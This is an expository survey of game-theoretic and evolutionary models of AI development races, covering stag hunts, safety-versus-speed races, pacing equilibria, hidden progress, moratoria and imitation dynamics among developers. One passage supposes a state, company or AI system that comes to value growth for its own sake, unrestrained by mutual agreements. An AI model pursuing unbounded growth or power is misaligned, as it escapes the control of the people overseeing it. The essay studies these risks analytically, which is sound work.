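Suppose that every developer in a large industry is Unsafe and earns 1, and that the game is the stag hunt. If a tenth of them become Safe, they earn 0.5 while the others earn 1.2, and Safe dies out. If four tenths become Safe at the same time, they earn 2 while the others earn 1.8, and Safe then spreads by itself. Selection cannot move the industry from Unsafe to Safe, because Safe developers grow more slowly than the rest until they make up a third of the total. Developers who foresee the higher earnings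 can agree to switch together.

The economist Armen Alchian described a similar obstacle for anyone who searches by trial and error. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he imagined a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it may first have to go down.

Taylor and Jonker found a related limit in their own theory. A group of newcomers with a mix of two strategies could do better on average than the existing population and still fail to take over, because one part of the group did much better than the other and the mix changed. The newcomers could have kept the mix and spread if they had shared their gains. Taylor and Jonker called this "concerted action" and thought analysing it would require a new kind of game theory.

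Agreement can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. If half of a large Unsafe industry binds itself to be Safe, the signatories' average earnings rise from 1 to 1.5, while the outsiders' rise from 1 to 3. Signatories who care only about their own results are better off, provided they can hold each other to the agreement. But if earnings determine growth, the signatories' share of the industry will shrink every year. Once it falls below a third, they earn less than they did before they signed.

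The clearest difference between the two accounts is that a player in a multipolar trap can be content with a treaty under which rivals gain more, while under selection the same treaty is a losing strategy from the start because only relative growth matters.

### Five developers sign a treaty

In a hypothetical industry of five Unsafe developers, all five sign a treaty they trust and become Safe the next day. No developer has grown, shrunk or closed. The replicator equation cannot describe this change, because it gives a rate of change of zero when no developer is Safe. A jump like this in a real industry would be strong evidence that the developers' choices, rather than their growth rates, had set the industry's level of caution.

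Selection may still determine how long the treaty lasts. Suppose a sixth company, founded after the other five signed, enters the industry without signing and plays Unsafe. In the stag hunt it earns 3, while each signatory averages 4 across its five rivals, so the newcomer grows more slowly than they do. In the prisoner's dilemma it earns 5 while they average 2.4, so it grows faster and could displace all five even if they keep to the treaty, unless fines or the prospect of later dealings changed the payoffs.

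How the five came to be Unsafe also matters. Game theory usually takes the players and their aims as given, but selection can change both, as it did with Alexander's workshop owners. If the five are the survivors of twenty, and the fifteen that failed were the careful ones, they may be in Deadlock and have no use for a treaty.

The replicator equation shows how an industry could reach that point. Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of R and P, which the equation does not compare, so Safe dies out in both. Growth can therefore favour people who want to race as easily as people who race reluctantly. If an industry waits for selection to run its course, fewer of its members may still want to stop.

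### Too few developers for averages

Hofbauer and Sigmund's version of the equation assumes that the population is infinitely large, or that the shares are averages over many populations. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so each developer's choice changes the earnings of all the others, and it matters that a developer never meets itself. The table shows average earnings when five developers play the stag hunt and each is equally likely to meet any of the others.

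| Safe developers, out of five | Each Safe developer earns | Each Unsafe developer earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

When two of the five developers are Safe, their share is 40%, which is above one third, so the replicator equation predicts that Safe will spread. But the two Safe developers earn 1.25 each and the three Unsafe ones earn 2. A developer that wanted to copy a successful rival would therefore choose an Unsafe one.

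A developer that works out the consequences of its own move may do the opposite of one that copies, even though both face the same payoffs. If one of the three Unsafe developers switched to Safe, its earnings would rise from 2 to 2.5. The two Safe developers also have a reason to switch, since either would earn 1.5 instead of 1.25 by turning Unsafe. Whether the industry ends up Safe could therefore depend on who acts first, which cannot be determined from averages.

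Small numbers also leave more room for luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. We can therefore infer little about a company's methods from its long survival unless we know how many similar companies started out. If one careful AI developer failed and one careless developer prospered, that would be very weak evidence that selection works against caution.

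### A developer that would rather close

Suppose the founders of one of five developers would rather close the company than play Unsafe. Game theory can easily describe this preference by assigning closure a higher value than any payoff from playing Unsafe, so the founders stay Safe whatever their rivals do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes the company easy to exploit. It earns 0 against four Unsafe rivals, which average 2. If earnings determine growth, the company stays the same size while the others expand, and eventually its customers and best engineers leave and it closes. The industry is now entirely Unsafe, although nobody in it has become less careful. Game theory can explain the founders' refusal to give in, and selection can explain why nobody like them is left. The founders made the right choice by their own standards, and their methods may survive if former employees take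 them to the other four companies.

In the stag hunt, such stubbornness can change what others do, but one committed developer isn't enough. A rival facing one Safe and three Unsafe developers still earns more from Unsafe (1.5) than from Safe (1.25). But if two of the five would rather close than choose Unsafe, and everyone knows it, a third earns more from Safe (2.5) than from Unsafe (2). The fourth then has an even stronger reason to join them, and so does the fifth. Two stubborn developers can therefore lead all five to Safe if the other three are far-sighted.

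If the other three only copied whoever was doing best, they would stay Unsafe, and the two committed developers would fall behind until they closed. The result therefore depends on how quickly the rivals reason through the situation. A publicly known refusal could be valuable in a small industry whose leaders reason about each other, but only if the refusers can stay in business while they wait.

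### Payoff and fitness

The founders who would rather close have a high payoff and a low fitness, because the things they value don't make a company grow. Similarly, a government can value prestige or security that brings its AI industry no customers. But payoff and fitness can differ even for companies that care only about profit.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews research on whether markets select the most profitable firms. They do in some simple models. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, for example, assumed fixed prices and the same technology for every firm. In their model, profit maximizers grew fastest by reinvesting their earnings and eventually dominated the market.

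Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner reached a different result for firms whose profits depend partly on luck. In their model, a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts it. The rules that give a firm the best chance of long-term survival differ from those that maximize expected profit.

This matters in an industry with few members. Suppose, for example, that a reckless developer has an 80% chance each year of doubling in size and a 20% chance of collapsing, while a careful one grows by 20% every year. The reckless developer's expected size rises by 60% a year, so reckless developers would soon dominate an industry of thousands if they collapsed independently. But each has only an 11% chance of lasting ten years. With just three reckless developers, the chance that at least one survives is 29%,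 or 11% if a single accident would ruin all three. In such a small industry, most likely only careful developers would remain after ten years, provided the collapses did not ruin them too.

Blume and Easley also showed in earlier work that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Prices depend on which firms have the most capital, and they determine which firms are most profitable, so the profitability ranking can keep changing. An AI developer's current growth rate may therefore be a poor guide to its fitness once the industry has changed. For instance, if nearly every developer released systems after a week of testing, customers might start to pay much more for a system tested for months.

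### Alchian and Penrose

Economists argued about choice and selection in the growth of firms long before anyone applied the question to AI. Alchian proposed in 1950 that an economist could often ignore what business leaders intend. He argued that the economy "selects" firms that make a profit, whatever their reasoning, and that a firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors. In a race, he wrote, the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". In his theory, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

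To show how little foresight the argument required, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might call them wise. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the pattern of travel would change even though no traveller had changed course. Similarly, Alchian argued, higher wages could make an industry use less labour even if every business leader denied having adjusted the workforce, because firms that already used less labour would be more likely to survive. He did not deny that people plan, but he argued that foresight is sufficient rather than necessary for such changes.

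The economist Edith Penrose replied in 1952 that this left out what most needs explaining. *George Gilder on the Evolutionary Metaphor* (Klein, 2006) quotes her argument that an organism does not will its own growth, whereas the people who run a firm do will the firm's growth. Explaining how a particular firm reached its size therefore requires describing decisions that particular people made.

Penrose also complained, as Levallois points out in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, that biological analogies distract from ethics and public policy and make the growth of firms seem inevitable. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to breeding a perfect rose by sacrificing the buds around it, and called this a law of nature and of God. An AI executive who says that the race will go on whatever anyone does is making a similar appeal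 to inevitability. Levallois reports that Penrose became more sympathetic to evolutionary explanations much later.

Penrose has the better case for frontier developers. There are few of them, and a handful of decisions about funding, staff and release dates explain much of their history. In Alchian's example, the observer needs thousands of travellers to predict which roads will stay busy. His argument is stronger for the many businesses that use AI, where a careless way of working could become normal because the firms that happened to adopt it did well. It also implies that even if every developer truthfully said in interviews that its standards had not changed, this would not show that the industry's standards had stayed the same.

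### When a competitor wants the race

Over the very long run, selection raises a problem that agreements may not solve. If every competitor would rather stop racing, better technology for making and checking promises might help them stop. But a state, company or AI system could come to value growth for its own sake. It would gain nothing from mutual restraint, so the others would have nothing to offer it.

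One reason for optimism is what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, a competitor with good aims can gather resources in the same ways as a ruthless one and differ only in how it finally uses them, so good aims are no handicap. The assumption fails if ruthlessness itself gives an advantage. For example, a competitor that refuses to lie cannot copy a strategy based on lying. One that wants to save resources for later cannot match a rival that burns all its resources to expand slightly faster, because copying the rival would destroy what it was trying to save.

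If good aims are a handicap, the remaining option is to stop competitors that seek only growth from arising or becoming too powerful. That could require a dangerous degree of control over everyone else, because whoever held it might use it badly or prevent useful change. Whether that danger is worth accepting depends on facts nobody yet knows, such as whether a small defender could hold out against a much larger attacker. It also depends on whether anyone creates a pure growth-seeker, since selection cannot favour one that doesn't exist. In a market, a company grows by giving people what they will pay for, which restrains it as long as people with decent aims still have most of the money.

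## What models of far-sighted developers predict

Models of far-sighted developers differ on whether a developer is more likely to cut its precautions before anybody has overtaken it or to hold back because it expects its rivals to hold back too. Much of the difference comes from what developers can see in each model and whether they can still react to it.

### A single decision about safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 only once. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

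A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ equals 1/*n*, which gives

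*s* = µ / (*en*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, and both *e* and µ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team wins less often and so has less to lose from a cut. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk down to zero. A larger µ also makes the race safer, because cutting precautions then makes up for less of a gap in skill.

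As Armstrong and colleagues point out, teams could also reach this equilibrium without much foresight, through a gradual race to the bottom.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows its own capability, and in the other, everyone knows everyone's. When *e* is 1 and µ is 3, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
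| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

Suppose that capabilities are public and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower must cut its own to just below *s* − Δ to win. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore not try to overtake only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead must keep its safety at or below 0.2 to stay in front, which means at least an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can take every precaution.

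In the two-team race in the table, the teams are less than 1 apart five times in nine. If they don't know the gap between them, neither cuts its precautions, because doing so probably wouldn't change who wins. Once they know the gap, they can limit their risk-taking to the races where they benefit from it.

These findings have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and µ are low. For example, with two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own, though total ignorance is still safest at 50%. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

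In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, the effect of publishing capabilities depends on how close the race is. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less. Public knowledge can also stop a state from wrongly believing that it is behind and racing to catch up. But states that find they are close have more reason to cut corners, so the danger is greatest when the leading developers are nearly level.

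### When developers can respond to each other

Teams that decide only once cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can each change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed.

The level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with is represented by a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed, slower than the developers' full speed. There is no risk as long as neither developer is above the threshold. Once the more capable developer passes it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as that developer gets further above the threshold. *Pacing* here means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

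Until a disaster happens, a developer's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Let *a* be the yearly growth in profits from a developer's own progress at full speed, *b* the yearly loss from its rival's progress at full speed, and *v* the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of full speed. The model assumes that *a* is greater than *b*, so both developers earn more if they advance together.

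The danger grows during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make the race worth as much to the developers as it is under the growing danger.

Profits grow faster under joint racing than under joint pacing, by (1 − *v*)(*a* − *b*). If the hazard is lower than this difference, joint pacing cannot last, because a developer that broke away would face the same hazard as in a joint race and earn at least as much, whatever its rival did.

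The second comparison is for a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *v*)*a* but avoids the danger until the rival catches up. If the hazard exceeds (1 − *v*)*a*, the leader slows down for a while even though it knows its rival will not, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

As an illustration, let *a* be 20% a year, *b* 10% and *v* one half.

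| Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5% a year | Only racing | Racing together pays both developers more than pacing together |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing | Both prefer joint pacing, but racing is the best reply to a rival that always races |
| Above 10% a year | Only pacing | A leader would slow down even for a rival that always races |

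In the middle region, the developers are in much the same position as players in a stag hunt, and the model does not predict which equilibrium they will reach. The terms "only racing" and "only pacing" are relative to the two patterns of behaviour that the theorem compares. In both patterns, developers respond to the current state of the race and not to its history. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing is the only possible outcome at low hazard even with more complicated strategies, but only if the developers discount the future heavily enough.

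### What leaders and followers do

In the pacing equilibrium, a developer that is behind always races. Only the leader's capability creates danger in this model, so the follower can catch up without making a disaster more likely. If the follower held back, the leader would also have less reason to wait.

The leader may slow down at once, or it may race to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pause until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the danger continued. When the developers are level, they race if they are below the threshold, keep pace with it if they are at it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If they are far above it, they race. Developers who would both have accepted a pause early in a race may therefore both reject one later.

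One of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples shows how much the leader's decision depends on expectations. Restated in years, it uses the growth rates above, a discount rate of 30% and an effective hazard of 9%. The leader is exactly on the safety threshold, one year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If it slows to the speed of the threshold, the rival catches up in two years. Racing immediately is worth 3.45 years of the leader's current profits. Slowing down is worth 3.70 if the rival will then pace too, but only 3.40 if the rival will go on racing. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to pace, even though the rival would act the same way for the first two years in either case.

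It is less plausible that the follower is free to race if its own work is dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that may use a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. The follower waits until it has caught up before using the technology, unless it is capable and its rival is bitterly hostile.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps mainly because developers then give up less growth by staying on the threshold. But if the danger rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly full speed.

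Developers can also keep each other to a pacing arrangement by threatening to race forever after any breach. The threat is credible if racing is the best reply to a rival that races. The arrangement with the highest payoffs for developers may not be the safest, though. In part of the middle region, patient developers can both get higher payoffs by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

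### Hidden progress

In practice, rivals can see a developer's released models but may know little about those it uses internally. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a new model is deployed and rivals can observe it. A developer that secretly breaks a pacing arrangement can then race for the whole delay before its rival reacts. If safety advances at half of full speed, a year of secret racing produces a lead worth six months of full-speed work. The rival will race once it finds out, but it can't remove that lead.

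Pacing fails at a low hazard no matter how short the delay in detecting cheating, and it survives any delay at a high hazard. At hazards in between, it survives delays only up to a maximum. With the same growth and discount rates as before, their formula puts this maximum at about ten and a half months for a constant hazard of 6% a year above the threshold, and at about two years for 7%. Developers have more time to detect cheating when the danger is greater, because a cheater would run a larger risk for the same lead.

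Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as those from the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay. The evaluators would have to inform rivals quickly. If an arrangement can survive a delay of only ten months, an accurate report published a year later would be too late to save it.

### Two kinds of transparency

Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance of capabilities is safest, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The findings are compatible because information has a different use in each model. In a race with a single decision, a team that knows its rival's capability can judge how many precautions it can take without falling behind. This knowledge cannot discourage cheating, because nobody gets to respond. When the race continues over time, a developer can also use information about capabilities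 to see whether a rival has sped up, so it can slow down without trusting the rival blindly.

In practice, a disclosure often reveals both whether a developer is keeping to an agreed limit and how capable its models are. An evaluator who confirms that a developer has kept to an agreed pace may also reveal that its best model is only slightly ahead of its rivals' models. If the developers have no way to respond to a breach, revealing this could make the race worse. Ideally, rivals would learn whether a limit is being kept without learning much about the models themselves.

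Even information about conduct can do harm when trust is low. An earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that stopping is permanent and that each developer suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but if it is weaker, the developers may be able to stop on an agreed date. Being able to detect quickly whether a rival has stopped then gives each developer a reason to continue past that date and stop only after seeing that the rival has.

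If the model's unit of time is taken as a year, a race in one example has a 63% chance of ending in disaster each year. Each developer thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The two can still stop on an agreed date if detecting whether a rival has stopped takes more than about two years and four months on average. If detection takes between seven months and two years and four months, neither will stop. If it takes less than seven months, it is worth stopping first, because a willing rival will follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore prevent the developers from stopping on an agreed date, even though a large improvement would mean they didn't need one.

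Safety warnings can also reveal progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. The proof helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. Ding mentions that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In the model, the laboratories with the most to lose from being chased withhold the proof most often.

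Paying laboratories to report can make rivals speed up more often. Over part of the model's range, doubling the reward for a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Without payments, voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident on balance, because a laboratory that would itself suffer from an accident warns only when the protection from warning outweighs the danger from a faster rival.

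### A moratorium out of self-interest

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than the worst possible defeat, which helps explain why their teams gamble. Roussel and colleagues also give their players one decision, but in their model a disaster can hurt a state many times more than a safe victory would help it, so self-interest can lead to a moratorium.

When two evenly matched states compete for a winner-takes-all prize, a mutual pause is stable if the cost of a disaster, C, is above about 1.6. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory worth 1, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, but its victory carries a 15% risk of disaster, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls below 0.5 when C passes the threshold.

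The result depends as much on the 15% risk as on C. If a president thinks that racing carries only a 5% risk but brings the same advantage in speed, a disaster must be about 6.8 times as bad as victory is good before the president prefers to keep the pause. At a 1% risk, it must be about 38 times as bad. The threshold rises more slowly under the paper's own formulas, to about 2.9 at a 5% risk, because they are based on the assumption that a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. A government that thinks its engineers have made fast development safe would reject that assumption.

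Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of the researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. The 15% figure is a reasonable summary of expert worry, but the argument holds only if the people who control AI policy share that worry. In the range where a pause requires trust, each government must also believe that the other is worried.

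Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also favors a pause, because states are less tempted to sprint when they are unsure that sprinting will win. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from about 1.6 to 0.8, and the cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced from about 8.9 to 2.2. Rapid progress in AI could therefore weaken the case for a moratorium by reducing this doubt, even as it makes the danger more vivid.

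As evidence that governments are becoming more worried, the paper cites President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, and a 2024 agreement by eleven countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These measures are also weak evidence of whether a government would accept a moratorium, because a state sacrifices far less by testing models than by giving up a possible lead.

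### If developers disagree about the danger

All these results are less secure if the developers disagree about how dangerous a race is, because the one that worries least can set the pace for both. In the earlier illustration, racing was the only equilibrium below a hazard of 5% a year, and pacing was the only one above 10%. Suppose developer A believes the hazard is 4% and developer B believes it is 12%. If they are equally capable, A will not keep pacing. Once A races, slowing down would lose B profits without reducing the danger, which now depends on A's capability, so B races too.

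Greater fear of a disaster may speed up the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "saviour premium", the extra value of winning to a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, and the developer puts the chance of avoiding one at 90% if it wins and 80% if its rival wins, the premium is 100. The premium grows in proportion to the loss. Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, in which case both hurry. This is a serious problem for the hope that rising alarm will lead to a moratorium, because alarm supports restraint only if people fear their own systems about as much as their rivals'.

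The models also assume that stopping helps. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety eventually catches up when a developer pauses. *Racing to Ruin* considers the case where the danger remains after everyone has stopped. A developer would then stop only if going further added enough to the danger, however high the danger already was. Raising the overall level of risk would prolong the race, because developers that expect a disaster anyway have less of a future to protect.

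### More developers and shorter horizons

Frontier AI has more than two developers, and in these models more competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes a disaster more likely if a firm reaches artificial general intelligence. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

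Trust is also harder when there are more developers. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of keeping to a pause, one with a single rival can be 90% sure that nobody else will break it, while one with nine rivals can be only 39% sure. *Racing to Ruin* argues that even a large group can hold back when everyone sees immediately who has stopped and knows that the others are rational. The last developer still racing would prefer to stop, so the one before it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first. This reasoning may fail if there is even one developer that nobody can observe or that will never stop.

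Pacing depends more on how far ahead developers look than racing does. Armstrong's teams could reach low safety through small, short-sighted cuts, but a leader that slows down has to care about what its rival will do years later. A chief executive who needs to raise money within six months may not. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for states, since a government that faces an election every four years may care more about the next one than about the country's long-run interest. In models by Han and colleagues, developers have no foresight and copy whoever is doing well.

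### Whether restraint reduces a shared disaster

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the prospect of a disaster that would ruin everyone should not make everyone careful, because the size of the disaster cancels out when a side compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Suppose deploying a system costs 10 and has a 90% chance of producing a prize of 100, and a failure costs each side 1,000. The side that deploys first expects 90 − 100 − 10, or −20. The side that lets its rival deploy first gets no prize but still bears the risk, so it expects −100, which is 80 worse. If a failure costs 10,000 instead, the two figures are −920 and −1,000, and the difference is still 80.

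This calculation assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys at once with the same chance of failure. If both waited, they could use the time to make the system safer, and the size of the disaster would matter again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader reduces the danger by slowing down because its rival needs time to catch up. If the rival is already level and determined to race, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger in that model either. The models therefore differ mainly about whether any one developer can make a shared disaster less likely, and less about whether people fear it.

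In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted everyone else's losses. But a catastrophe for the public could leave the developers in business. Suppose that racing brings a 12% yearly chance of catastrophe, but only a third of catastrophes would end the developers' profits. The developers would then act on a yearly hazard of only 4%. In the earlier illustration, that makes racing the only equilibrium, although the developers would pace if every catastrophe ended their profits.

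## What models of imitating developers predict, and a test with people

The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model work out how a rival will respond years from now. Real companies may simply copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) modelled an AI race on that assumption, and several later papers added penalties, pledges and unequal networks to the model. In 2026 one member of the group and a colleague published an experiment in which people played a similar race.

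### A race among copiers

Two developers compete to dominate some field with AI, which takes 100 rounds of careful work. In each round, a Safe developer advances one step and pays 1 for its precautions, while an Unsafe developer advances 1.5 steps and pays nothing. They split 4 units of market income per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins 10,000, or they share it if they finish together. An Unsafe developer may lose everything it has gained in a setback. The chance of this is *p* for a developer that is Unsafe in every round, and half of *p* for one that is Unsafe half the time.

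The model has a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs. Now and then a developer compares its average earnings with those of another, chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference))

where the difference is what the other developer earns minus what the first one earns. The number β, called the intensity of selection, sets how closely copying follows success. If a rival earns 50 more per round, a developer copies it 99% of the time when β is 0.1, but only 62% of the time when β is 0.01. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, so a strategy that has vanished can return.

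The prize is so large that the other income hardly matters. Two Safe developers share it after 100 rounds, so each gets 50 per round. Two Unsafe developers share it after 67 rounds, so each gets 75 per round if there is no setback, or 75(1 − *p*) on average. An Unsafe developer that meets a Safe one takes the whole prize and averages 150(1 − *p*) per round, while the Safe one gets nothing. These four payoffs are, in that order, the R, P, T and S of the earlier games, and their ranking depends on *p*.

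| Risk of a setback (*p*) | Game | What copying leads to | What pays developers more if all do it | Name of the zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe | Safe | Dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Unsafe | Safe | Dilemma |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe | Safe | Compliance |

The 33% boundary is where 75(1 − *p*) falls below 50. In general, the boundary is 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is an Unsafe developer's speed relative to a Safe one's.

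The 78% boundary comes from how developers copy each other. They sometimes copy a less successful rival by mistake, so the industry occasionally drifts from all-Safe to all-Unsafe or back. It spends most of its time in whichever state is easier to reach. In a large population, that is the state whose strategy earns more when the industry is evenly split. With an even split, Safe developers average 25 and Unsafe developers average 112.5(1 − *p*), so Safe earns more when *p* is above 78%, or above 1 − 1/(3*s*) in general.

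Foresight would help if *p* is between 67% and 78%. At 70%, for example, a developer that expects its rival to be Safe earns 50 by being Safe too and 45 by racing, so developers who trusted each other could hold back from racing. Under the replicator equation, however, Safe spreads by itself only once about 82% of the industry is already Safe.

The dilemma zone also depends on how much time precautions take. It would run from 9% to 70% if skipping them made a developer only 10% faster, and from 67% to 89% if skipping them tripled its speed. In a race among five developers at the original speeds, the lower boundary stays at 33% but the upper one rises to 94%, because a group of five is more likely to include an Unsafe developer that takes the prize from the others.

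### What "collectively better" leaves out

Han and colleagues regard the spread of Unsafe in the innovation zone as beneficial and warn that regulation there would do harm. Their reasoning depends on measuring the benefit as earnings per round. Two Unsafe developers don't win a larger prize than two Safe ones, but they win it 33 rounds sooner. If Han and colleagues measured the total prize instead, mutual Unsafe would be worth about 5,000(1 − *p*) to each developer and mutual Safe about 5,000, and the innovation zone would almost disappear. Speed may well be worth that much for a drug that would save lives every month, but it is harder to see why it would be for a dominant position that lasts for decades.

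The measure also covers only the developers, since social welfare in the model is their average payoff. Suppose each setback also causes the public a loss equal to what a successful Unsafe developer earns in a mutual race. Mutual Safe is then better for society once *p* is above 17%, rather than 33%. If the public loses nine times as much, the boundary drops to about 3%. These losses don't change the developers' own earnings, so copying still leads to Unsafe for *p* up to 78%. A race the model places in the innovation zone could therefore be a serious problem for everyone outside the industry.

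Han and colleagues did test a version in which a setback also hurts a Safe rival. It made little difference to short races, because a Safe developer that has lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend the emphasis on private risk by arguing that many of the worst dangers of AI may fall first on its developers and their immediate users. That may be true, but the boundary depends on the total harm, including harm to people affected later.

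The same review criticises the field for assuming that the winner takes almost everything, even though open and commercial AI models already coexist. Sharing the prize would help. For example, if a Safe developer that came second still got a fifth of the prize, the dilemma zone would end at 64% instead of 78%.

### Short races and long ones

People who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move, so Han and colleagues added conditional developers, which start Safe and then copy their rival's previous move. In a short race this changes almost nothing. A conditional developer that meets an Unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round. It then switches to Unsafe too, but since both now move at the same speed, it never catches up, and the Unsafe developer wins the whole prize.

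If the prize is a million rounds away, regular market income matters more than the prize, and an Unsafe developer can exploit a conditional one in only one of those rounds. With no outside monitoring, conditional developers then tend to replace Unsafe ones once *p* is above 25%. Two Safe developers earn more than two Unsafe ones only when *p* is above 50%, because precautions use up half of each Safe developer's market income. Between 25% and 50%, the industry is therefore more careful than is good for its profits, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking there. This suggestion again has the weakness of ignoring harm to anyone else.

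How long developers think the race will last may matter more than how long it actually lasts. If companies that had been competing for customers come to believe that a decisive prize is only a few years away, they move from a race in which retaliation protects caution to one in which it doesn't. Han and colleagues mention that talk of how close the goal is could strongly affect the race, but leave this out of their model.

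### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

In a short race only speed matters, so a penalty has to slow the offender down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added Safe developers who slow an Unsafe rival after seeing what it did, but lose some speed themselves. These developers might, for example, report the rival to the authorities or refuse to share knowledge with it.

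Sanctions of this kind reduced Unsafe play in the dilemma zone even when they were wasteful. If a sanction completely stops both developers, Safe punishers do better than Unsafe developers throughout the zone. This differs from most models of cooperation, in which punishment works only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender. Here the punisher was going to lose the race anyway, so it gives up little by stopping both developers.

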